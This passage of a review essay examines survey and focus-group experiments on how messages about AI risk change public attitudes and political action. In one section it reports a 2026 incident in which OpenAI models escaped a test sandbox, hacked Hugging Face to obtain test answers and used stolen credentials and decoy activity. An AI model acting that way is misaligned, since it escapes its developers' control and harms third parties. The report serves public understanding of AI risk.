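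These effects are much larger than any from a three-paragraph speech, but a long personal conversation is a much stronger treatment. Hackenburg and colleagues did not compare a form inside the study with a link at the end, so their results can't show how many signatures Battiston's team lost by putting the link at the end.

The more useful finding for campaigners is that a strategy's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on signing. In the second experiment, conversations full of facts about the issue were among the best of the eight strategies at changing attitudes, yet they raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points. A moderate correlation could have been missed, because there were only eight strategies and their effects on signing were fairly similar. But the first experiment, which had 15 conditions,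 found no correlation either.

Attitudes also changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. This could explain the pattern in Battiston's experiment. The pessimistic speech made people worry about job losses mainly if they had been optimistic before. These new converts may say in a survey that the government should step in, but they are not the people most likely to sign a petition. Meanwhile, 66% of respondents already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so they learned little from the speech and gained no new reason to act.

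Battiston and colleagues calculated that a 3% signing rate would mean 6.8 million signatures in the United States, 3.3 million in Germany and 1.8 million in Italy. A campaign can't count on those numbers, because a company had paid the signers to spend 15 minutes on the survey before they saw the link.

The team had hoped to match the 320 signatures to questionnaires by their timing, but the paper reports that this did not work, so nobody knows which speech each signer had read. The claim about reduced mobilisation therefore rests entirely on what people said they would do, and most of them did not do it. Even with perfect tracing, there were so few signatures that the experiment could have reliably detected a speech's effect only if the speech had raised the signing rate by nearly half.

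### How far the result carries

The speeches were about the economy. None mentioned extinction, loss of control, surveillance or children, so the experiment does not test a capability frame, and it tests a power frame only through one phrase about tycoons. The texts also treated AI together with industrial robots, so some readers may have been thinking of factory automation, a much older problem than superintelligence.

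Speeches by an invented politician are also a poor test of politicisation, because in real politics people learn which parties support a policy and which oppose it, and they react to that as much as to the argument. These speeches ended with a promise that the government would deal with the matter, which could make signing seem unnecessary. Campaigners, by contrast, usually tell people that politicians will do nothing unless the public insists. An experiment could test whether the promise discourages signing by ending the same warning with either a promise or a request for help.

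The effects on policy views did not last. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again in December 2024 and January 2025, the groups no longer differed on whether policymakers should intervene or on any specific policy. About half of these respondents said they had become or would become politically active on the topic, mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues.

Battiston and colleagues found that automation and AI hardly appeared in party leaders' Facebook posts or recent election programmes in the three countries. They use their experiment's results to argue that politicians had avoided AI because parties look for issues that divide voters, and AI was not one. People who read about it moved towards the balanced petition or signed nothing. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2024) reached a different view in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based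 on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians. They found that a significant part of the public sees AI as a threat that harms consumers and replaces workers, and argue that AI could become politicised because its harms and benefits are spread unequally.

Later events in the United States support the second view, since AI had become a campaign issue by the autumn of 2026. The experiment could still be right about 2024, when respondents had seen few politicians fight over AI and those with no firm opinion may have found a balanced petition a natural choice. The speeches lowered willingness to sign most among people who had no clear view of AI's effect on jobs. There are probably fewer such people now, so a repeat of the experiment could produce a different result.

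### Messages about AI's environmental effects

A second experiment tested a different present-harm frame and asked about people's own behaviour as well as policy. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans through the online platform Prolific. One group read nothing, and the others read a paragraph on how AI could help or harm the environment. The paragraph cited either a scientist or a news article.

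According to the negative text, adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does, and AI's worldwide use could rival that of the Netherlands or Argentina. The positive text described how AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more in combination with other measures. Respondents answered on sliders from −100 to +100.

| Statement or intention | Average with no text | Effect of negative text | Effect of positive text |
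|---|---|---|---|
| AI will affect the environment positively | 8.5 | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | 41.7 | +5.4 (borderline) | −4.2 (not significant) |
| Government should support AI-enabled heating and cooling | 6.7 | −6.3 | +15.4 |
| Will use chatbots more over the next six months | 25.9 | −9.3 | −0.6 (not significant) |
| Will buy a chatbot subscription | −47.3 | −4.1 (not significant) | +8.0 |
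| Prefers a traditional thermostat to an AI-enabled one | 19.6 | −2.3 (not significant) | −11.2 |

The negative text changed beliefs about the environment more than five times as much as it changed support for regulation. The smaller effect is also uncertain. The researchers used a one-sided test because they had predicted the effect's direction, and it gave a p-value of 0.027. The usual two-sided test gives 0.053, just above the conventional threshold, and without adjustments for respondents' backgrounds the p-value is 0.10. Citing a scientist rather than a journalist made almost no difference.

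The effect on chatbot use was larger and had stronger statistical support, but people who read the negative text still expected to use chatbots more than before, with an average of about 17 instead of 26. All of these "behavioural" outcomes are stated intentions. Brodeur and colleagues did not observe whether anyone closed an account or bought a thermostat, and after the petition experiment it would be rash to assume that many would.

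Respondents could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. The consent form described a study of AI use and the environment, and right after reading the text, respondents had to say whether it had presented AI's impact as good or bad. Some may have moved the next slider to match. The positive text was also about building controls and the negative one about chatbots, so it is not surprising that the positive text did most for subsidies and thermostats, while the negative text did most to reduce planned chatbot use.

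Prolific users may also have had more to learn than other Americans. Those who read no text thought on average that AI would be slightly good for the environment. AP-NORC's national poll, *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), found that 72% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, and nearly twice as many expected AI to hurt the environment as to help it. A text about electricity use would probably change fewer minds among the general public.

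By July 2026, opposition to AI's energy use had gone beyond survey answers to include a nationwide protest against the expansion of data centres, according to Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026). The negative text that Brodeur's team tested compared AI's electricity use with that of whole countries and did not mention data centres or where companies build them. The experiment therefore did not measure how people would respond to a much more specific threat, such as a data centre proposed near their home, when deciding whether to attend a planning meeting about it.

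## What an extinction warning does to its readers

Neither the petition experiment nor the environmental one included a warning about extinction. Critics of such warnings say that talk of a future catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this distraction suits technology companies. If they are right, a campaign that leads with extinction weakens campaigns about present harms, including those that want many of the same laws.

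In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people to test whether extinction warnings draw attention away from AI's present harms. Headlines about extinction made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently lower readers' ratings of present harms.

### Headlines about catastrophe and headlines about bias

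The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw no headlines, and the other three each saw five headlines with their opening lines. These covered AI's existential risks for one group, its immediate risks for another and its benefits for the third. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the three sets would differ in content but not in tone. The headlines were probably less blunt than a campaign slogan would be.

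All participants came from Prolific. The first experiment, in February 2024, surveyed 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, surveyed 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, surveyed 4,800 Americans. The paper appeared in April 2025, but its results describe opinion in early 2024.

Participants rated harms in up to three ways. Capability was how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Likelihood was the chance of the harm occurring within ten years, and impact was how significant it would be if it occurred. The researchers added the second and third questions after February, when they realised the first might be mixing the two ideas.

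The table compares people who saw the extinction headlines with people who saw none. The last column gives the p-value after correcting for the 69 hypotheses the researchers had registered.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
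| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are positive, although only February's is clearly distinguishable from zero. If extinction warnings distracted people from immediate harm, the estimates should be negative.

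The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which is the largest effect in the table and just misses statistical significance. The June experiment did not reproduce it. The published p-values imply that the two impact estimates differ by more than chance would usually produce, so a difference between the experiments may have mattered. Half of the May participants were British, and each May participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas the June participants rated all of them. A simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2. The evidence on impact is therefore less reassuring than the paper's title suggests.

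The June experiment was large enough to rule out a strong distraction effect. Its results are consistent with a fall of at most about 0.2 points in ratings of capability, likelihood and impact, each on a ten-point scale. An effect that small would hardly matter to a campaign against biased hiring software.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, argues that learning about a new danger from a technology rarely makes its other dangers seem smaller. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who worried about one AI danger tended to worry about the rest, which fits this view.

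### What the distraction result leaves open

Ratings are a poor measure of distraction because distraction is about priorities. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the risks, but they based their published test on the ratings. They also list supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI among the 19 outcomes they measured. Their article gives no results for either, so its findings are about beliefs rather than action.

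The experiments also can't show what happens inside governments, newsrooms and foundations, where a minister's time or a grant spent on one risk is unavailable for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* says the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leave open whether existential risk displaces other subjects when institutions set agendas, fund research and hire experts. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

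Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, publicly said he had been wrong. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes a comment in which he says he thinks distraction has happened neither in individual opinion nor among the coalitions that lobby on AI policy. Since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, he says, the people concerned with safety and the people concerned with ethics have often benefited from each other's work, despite their general reluctance to cooperate. This is an informed observer's judgement of a few years of politics, without experimental evidence.

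The post's author thinks the damage runs in the other direction, and that some officials became hostile to the word "safety" because they associated it with AI ethics. A reader of the post pointed out that even if the experiments show extinction warnings don't reduce concern about bias, they don't show that warnings about bias leave concern about extinction intact. A campaign that talks only about jobs or children might make extinction seem less urgent. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about immediate risks, and a chart in their article shows its ratings beside the other groups'. But their reported regressions cover only the extinction headlines, so the article does not test this possibility directly.

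The chart also shows that participants thought AI much less capable of causing an existential catastrophe than of causing immediate harm, and thought a catastrophe less likely. But they rated the impact of the two about the same. Human extinction seems far more significant than misinformation, so either the scale did not go high enough to show the difference or people were not picturing literal extinction when they answered.

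In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes stated the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

### Fear raises concern, and hope may raise support for regulation

Several smaller studies have examined how to warn people about catastrophic AI. Most date from before 2025, when fewer people had heard the argument, and none measured whether people took action. One measured intentions, and the others measured only concern, policy views or estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

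In the study that asked about intentions, a master's student compared fear with hope by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused it or it escaped control. The fearful version covered only the risks. The hopeful version stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

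The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of the fearful article's readers rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of people who read nothing. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of that in the group that read nothing. These results count against the suggestion by Trippenbach and colleagues, based on terror management theory, that reminders of death make people dismiss the warning. However, readers found the fearful article less credible, which reduced its effect.

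The student also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles increased support, the hopeful one most, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. With about 300 people per group, the study could reliably detect a difference between two articles only if it was nearly a quarter of a standard deviation or larger. The evidence that fear raises concern most is therefore much stronger than the evidence that hope raises support for regulation most.

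The student's explanation for the pattern is more useful than the ranking. The hopeful article seems to have succeeded because it was more credible and made regulation seem more likely to work. It did not succeed by keeping people calm, since readers who felt more fear supported regulation more. Research on protest also finds that people act when they think action can succeed. If the student is right, a campaigner could keep the frightening description and add a convincing explanation of how a regulator would reduce the danger. The mixed article was a rough test of this approach, and it did not beat the other two.

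The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most, and readers who felt more hopeful tended to support the pause less. Someone who thinks that efforts to make AI safe are going well has less reason to want a pause.

The student also asked whether people intended to look for more information about AI risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months. Readers of both the fearful and hopeful articles intended to do so more strongly than people who had read nothing, though the effects were small. Strong fear and strong hope were each associated with a greater intention to engage, so a dull article might be the worst choice for a campaign that depends on word of mouth.

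Two weaknesses affect all of these results. There was only one article for each emotion, so some other feature of the writing could explain a difference. The student also could not randomly assign people's feelings. People already inclined to favour regulation may have felt more afraid when reading, in which case the fear did not cause the support. The student also acknowledged testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

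### Stories with one victim

Warnings can also take the form of stories. For an honours thesis led by Tabi Ward, researchers wrote short stories about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read one story and rated their concern before and after reading it. This too is early evidence, since ChatGPT wrote the first drafts of the stories in June 2023.

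Every story raised concern, and those with a single victim raised it slightly more, by 0.06 of a point on the concern scale (p = 0.016). Readers found the single-victim stories more vivid, and a statistical analysis attributed about two-thirds of the difference to vividness. A caption under one chart states that readers found these stories less vivid, but this is probably a mistake, because the text and the regression results contradict it.

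The study's most compelling story was about a person harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent, and it was the only one set in the future instead of based on news reports. None of the stories described extinction, but this result is useful to people who warn about it, because they have no victims to interview in advance and a fictional victim can apparently be compelling. It remains untested whether this works for a machine that escapes human control, which is harder to picture than a poison.

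One reader of *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* objected to using concern as a measure of success. The reader argued that more concern is a good sign if people have understood something true, but a poor target by itself, because a misleading story could raise it just as well. The objection applies to nearly every study of this kind, since few check what participants have understood.

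More vivid messages may also fail to change behaviour. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a climate experiment with 1,654 people, some participants read an AI-written letter from a person or child living in the future, and others read a factual report. Compared with the report, neither kind of letter had a statistically significant effect on support for climate policy or willingness to give a bonus payment to a reforestation charity. Giving up money is a stronger test than rating one's concern, and a study of AI stories could easily include a similar donation choice.

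### Arguments, and what people say they have learned

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) is the earliest test of written arguments. The blog's readers were given persuasive essays about AI risk, and their average concern rose by 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. They were an unusual audience because they already followed a blog that covered the subject, and seven in ten finished everything they were given.

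Seven years later, a study found larger changes. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes how Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, showed 500 American and Dutch people one item each, such as an interview, a newspaper article or a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles. The study had no control group that saw no warning, so some of the rise may have come from asking people the same question twice.

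AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* gives reason to take that problem seriously. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, called the work a "small and scrappy poll". It asked about 570 Americans, in four rounds before 2025, how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each person then read one of eleven short arguments and answered again.

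In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. If those who changed their estimate were equally likely to move either way, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 17.

One of the eleven arguments was a control, which presented AI's likely contribution to music production as a threat to humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling. It ranked third from last at raising estimates of catastrophe, and a control should rank low, but AI Impacts thought its results looked much like those of the genuine arguments overall. Only about 45 people read each argument, so the rankings are unreliable. Some answers were also hard to reconcile. One participant scored an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26%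 to zero.

Subject to that caution, the arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people using AI to make catastrophic tools. Arguments about AI systems as a rival species or as agents with their own goals ranked lower. Quinnipiac's poll two years later similarly found more people worried about humans using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents.

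The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, although campaigners use it constantly. A commenter plausibly suggested that the experts' estimate of the risk gave most participants a reason to worry less. The text said that experts put the chance of extinction at a level such as 5%, but participants' own estimates had started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%. In Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, by contrast, 25 people read a text about experts' concerns, and it came second of four texts at raising self-reported concern, behind a story about gradually losing control of AI. The differences between the four texts were not statistically significant, and readers also spent longest on the story. If the commenter is right, campaigners would do better to report that experts are worried than to quote the experts' probabilities.

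The way researchers ask about a change affects the result even more than the text does. In Wilson's pilot, which had 100 participants including 20 friends and relatives, 79% said the reading had made them more concerned. AI Impacts asked for an estimate before and after reading, and only 20% raised theirs. The texts and questions differed, but part of the gap probably comes from politeness. Readers can easily agree that a serious warning had an effect, but to give a different number they must have changed their minds or at least forgotten their first answer.

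Counterarguments had a strong effect in the AI Impacts polls. The first round listed objections beneath each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. When AI Impacts removed the objections, estimates rose overall. The first round had only 40 participants, but the result suggests that campaigners who test messages without opponents' replies may overestimate how well those messages work.

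### The audience at Harvard

A live speaker, unlike a list on a screen, can answer objections. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued at Harvard for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

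*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports Kestin and Soares's survey of the audience. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, which the researchers recorded by their midpoints, and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimates.

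| How much people said they had known before | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups started with similar estimates, so their starting points don't explain why the newcomers moved more. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, which is too few to interpret. Kestin and Soares nevertheless suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments.

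Part of the pattern may have another explanation. The survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event, so people who were surprised by the talk might have decided that they had known less than they thought. That would put persuaded people in the "a little" row.

The larger problem is that the audience chose to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The organisers publicised the talk mainly to Harvard's arts and sciences faculty and to a bookshop's mailing list. Before Soares spoke, 93% of those surveyed agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier surveys. Even the newcomers were interested enough to come, so their shift is weak evidence of how a person with no interest would react to an advertisement.

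The results also cover only half of the roughly 180 people who attended, because the researchers could match before-and-after answers for only 89. If nobody else changed their mind, the talk raised the estimates of about one attendee in six. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Those who answered both may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two researchers, though anonymous polling would have reduced that pressure.

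The share of respondents who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. The survey had no questions about whether they planned to write to a legislator, join a group or give money.

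## When a real incident replaced expert warnings

Soares's listeners at Harvard had chosen to hear a talk about extinction. In the summer of 2026, the American message-testing firm Engagious tried to make AI catastrophe believable to focus groups of conservatives and liberals. Its first script relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second described a recent break-in by AI models, and both groups began to find catastrophe plausible.

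Engagious ran the first round of dial tests on July 28 and 29 and the second on August 13 and 20, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The second version of the script had four steps:

1. **Present problems.** AI threatens jobs, children and privacy, dehumanises people, and brings data centres.
2. **An emerging problem.** A model made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.
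3. **Future problems.** People could use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI could threaten humans by itself.
4. **Government measures.** The companies are not taking safety seriously, so the government should step in.

The fourth step listed six measures. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, and companies would have to report worrying incidents and keep a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres.

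The script follows the advice to start with everyday harms but doesn't test it, because Engagious does not report trying the steps in another order. The script also combines all three main frames. The first step is about present harm, and the third covers both people who use AI to gain power and AI that escapes control. The tests therefore can't show which frame works best, and are more useful for comparing two ways of making the third step believable.

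### From three executives to one break-in

In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run companies that build advanced AI, were worried. Conservatives were unconvinced, and Engagious found that the argument about future catastrophe came across as conjecture.

The second script replaced the three men with the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models broke out of an isolated environment through an unknown software flaw during a test of their hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers, and took them.

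Engagious reports that this story had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident before their session, and many were horrified. The firm had expected to win people's trust by talking about present harms and then move on to catastrophe without needing a real example in between.

The script changed in other ways too.

| Part of the script | First round | Second round | Reaction Engagious reports |
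|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to believe in catastrophic risk | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face incident | Catastrophe no longer seemed like fearmongering |
| What AI does to people | It makes them "dumber" | It is "dehumanizing" | The second wording scored much better, slightly more so with liberals |
| Likeness to science fiction | Not openly acknowledged | Openly acknowledged | Participants brought up films and television series |

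Any of these changes could have made the second script more persuasive. Dropping the three executives might have helped even if nothing had replaced them. Acknowledging the likeness to science fiction might have made sceptics less likely to object. Engagious also had two weeks to improve its writing, and the news about AI had changed.

News of the incident is a less likely explanation. Engagious writes that the incident's full extent came to light between the two rounds, but the main facts were public earlier. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, before the company knew whose models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) covered OpenAI's admission on July 21, a week before the first session. Most participants didn't know about the incident when they took part. Even a dramatic incident may have no effect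 on people who don't follow technology news until somebody tells them about it.

### How much the tests can show

Engagious's summary contains no participant numbers or dial scores, so readers can't check how large the "sizable" effect was. Focus groups are usually small. If 20 conservatives took part in each round, the share who found catastrophe plausible would have had to rise by about 40 percentage points, for example from 30% to 70%, for the firm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the rounds.

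Even that calculation is generous, because it treats participants as independent. In a focus group, people hear one another react, and one horrified participant can influence the rest. Engagious also did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, so the conservatives in the second round may already have been more open to the argument than those in the first.

A proper experiment would randomly assign several thousand people to read the executives' warnings, the story of the incident, both or neither, with the rest of the script unchanged. It could end by asking them to sign a real petition, since Engagious did not measure whether anyone signed, donated or called a legislator.

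Knowing the sponsor would also help readers judge the results, but the summary doesn't name one. Engagious works for clients, and its website carries praise from the International Franchise Association, the ClearPath Foundation and an insurance trade group. Engagious' *Swing Voter Project* describes the firm as a "research and message refinement consultancy". The summary calls the main script "pro-safety" and the other one "opposition", and its six measures look like a legislative programme, so the client was probably an organisation that wants AI regulation. Whoever the client was, Engagious sells message refinement, so it has a commercial interest in showing that a second draft beats the first.

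The firm did test an opposing script, which few studies of AI messages do. Its claims were that AI would bring better health, longer lives, more food and a stronger economy, solve its own energy problem and give children an "infinitely patient tutor". Participants didn't believe many of these claims, but real opponents would probably choose better arguments and would certainly respond to the story about Hugging Face.

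In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach writes that about 17,600 recorded actions "do not make a rogue AI", and wants people to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed. By OpenAI's own account, its researchers had prompted the models to find advanced ways of hacking and had left off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. An opponent could answer that OpenAI told its models to hack without those safeguards and should have expected them to hack something.

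That reply explains why the models were trying to hack, but not why they attacked another company. OpenAI says they worked out for themselves that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and went to "extreme lengths" for a narrow goal. People who warn about loss of control have long predicted something close to this, that a system would pursue the task it was given in a way its developers did not want. The incident doesn't show that a model would seek power or wish anyone harm.

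Campaigners can also weaken the story by exaggerating it. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Engagious says its script described "deception". The companies described stolen credentials, cheating on a test and decoy activity, but no model lying to a person. Listeners who later learn such details may feel misled, and dial tests end too early to measure that reaction.

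### Why an incident might persuade

To believe an executive's warning, listeners have to trust the executive's judgement about the future, whereas the break-in had already happened, and both the company responsible and the victim had confirmed it. Most participants had never heard the story, so its effect may last longer than a reminder's would, although Engagious did no follow-up to test this.

The Argument reports that its director of political data compared AI with the Supreme Court's reversal of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. The reversal was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that AI might likewise become a priority for voters only after a crisis. The comparison has limits, because the reversal immediately changed the law for millions of women, while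 few people outside the industry felt any effect from the Hugging Face incident.

YouGov found conservatives equally worried about AI ending humanity in 2023 and 2026, so national polling doesn't show that events alone had moved them. This is consistent with the dial tests, since few participants had heard of the incident. But it means that participants' reactions in a guided session are a poor predictor of the effect of news coverage.

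### Measures, machines and films

Participants in the first round supported all six government measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign that only needs agreement with those measures may therefore not need to mention catastrophe. People can want a kill switch as a precaution without expecting anyone to use it. Belief in the danger might still affect how strongly they care, but Engagious does not report whether people who feared catastrophe ranked AI higher among their concerns.

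Conservatives and liberals had different doubts about government. Conservatives mistrusted bureaucracy. They accepted regulation "grudgingly" after hearing about present and future risks, but were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation". Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" A campaign that has persuaded liberals of the danger may therefore still need to persuade them that regulation would work.

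Conservatives also worried more about China and other countries getting hold of chips. Some of the men objected that American rules would do nothing to restrain China. People usually raise this objection to argue against regulation, but in these groups it led most of the men who raised it to support wider regulation through a binding international agreement.

The argument that AI makes people "dumber" failed because users did not think it was happening to them, though they were much more willing to believe it about children. "Dehumanizing" may have done better because it is a criticism of the technology and doesn't insult the listener. But the two words also describe different harms. A person can feel that a chatbot has replaced human contact without feeling less intelligent.

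Campaigners often avoid anything that sounds like a film because they fear people won't take them seriously. Engagious did the opposite in its second script, and participants responded with *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The firm thinks the films gave them a familiar reference point. People also think of these films without a script. One reader commented under Hugging Face's own disclosure, "Literally the plot of terminator 2". Since listeners will probably make the comparison anyway, a speaker loses little by making it first. The tests don't show that mentioning the films helped, because the same script also introduced a real incident.

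### Who people believe about AI

Distrust of company leaders is an obvious explanation for the first script's failure. CNBC and Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine technology leaders they trusted to act responsibly on AI (n = 1,088; Euronews, 2026). TechSpot reports that 30% trusted Musk and 24% trusted Amodei. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69% did not trust Altman and that only 35% trusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella, the most trusted of the nine.

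Trust and distrust add up to 100% for every leader with both figures available, so the results have no separate share for people with no opinion. Amodei may have scored below Musk partly because fewer people knew who he was.

Older adults don't seem much more trusting. Ludwig (2026), in *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*, reports that 33% of all American adults were confident that technology leaders would act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for any other group Pew Research Center asked about in the November survey. In May 2025, Gallup found that 69% of Americans had little or no trust in businesses in general to use AI responsibly. Trust was lower still in 2023, at 21%.

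None of these questions measures whether people believe an executive who says AI is dangerous. Someone who thinks Altman would behave irresponsibly might take his warning very seriously, because he seems to be admitting something against his own interest. Someone else might hear it as a boast about his product's power. The liberals Engagious studied found the executives' warnings fairly convincing, so general distrust can't be the whole explanation. The speakers also weren't all strangers to conservatives, since Musk had campaigned for President Trump and worked in his administration.

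The test is also weak evidence about expert warnings in general, because all three messengers run AI companies. Engagious did not test an independent scientist, a military officer or a religious leader. In the AI Impacts poll, an argument from expert opinion did badly, but it quoted a probability lower than many readers' own estimates. An experiment that attributed the same warning to different speakers would be better evidence than either study.

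Another weakness of expert warnings is that opponents can find experts who disagree. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote in April that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole human species. Its article was about AI safety groups that had begun recruiting online content creators, as an alternative to experts, to talk about the risks. Followers may trust a creator more than a chief executive, but they could lose that trust if they learn the creator was paid for the message.

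*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of social media posts accusing people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign, sometimes for the benefit of OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own motives were promoting these accusations, but concedes that many well-funded groups were trying to publicise AI risk and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. The accusation is easier to believe about a script built around Altman and Amodei than about one built around a documented break-in, because the break-in gives opponents less to say about who is speaking.

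Politicians were quick to use the incident. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi quotes Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, who cited it when he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Sponsors from both parties give conservative and liberal listeners someone to trust, which three technology executives could not do.

Some advocates think this balance matters less than people suppose. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, November 2026) argued that when a partisan adopts an already popular position, the partisan looks better and the position looks no worse. One example is Senator Bernie Sanders's opposition to Flock surveillance cameras, which many right-wing users shared approvingly even though they disliked him. A few social media reactions are weak evidence, and they come from people who already cared enough about the cameras to comment. In the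 Swiss referendum experiment, voters fell back on party loyalty during a heated campaign. Support for AI rules may be broad enough to avoid that, but a conservative who is unsure about catastrophe could still respond differently to Sanders than to Moran, even if both told the same story about Hugging Face.

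## What the technology is called: experiments on names, and "Super Intelligence"

Engagious replaced "dumber" with "dehumanizing" in a script that it was also rewriting in other ways, so its dial tests can't isolate the effect of any single word. Other researchers have changed only the technology's name or description. They have found that a name affects what people imagine the technology to be, but they have much less evidence that it affects what people want done about it.

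### Ten names for one system

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) compared ten names in two online experiments. In one, 397 English-speaking adults each read a single term, such as "algorithm", "robot" or "artificial intelligence", with no description of the system or its use, and rated it for six properties from 1 to 5. The table gives average ratings for three of the properties and six of the terms. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from "artificial intelligence".

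| Term | Controllable by humans | Human-like, for example in having intentions | Capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
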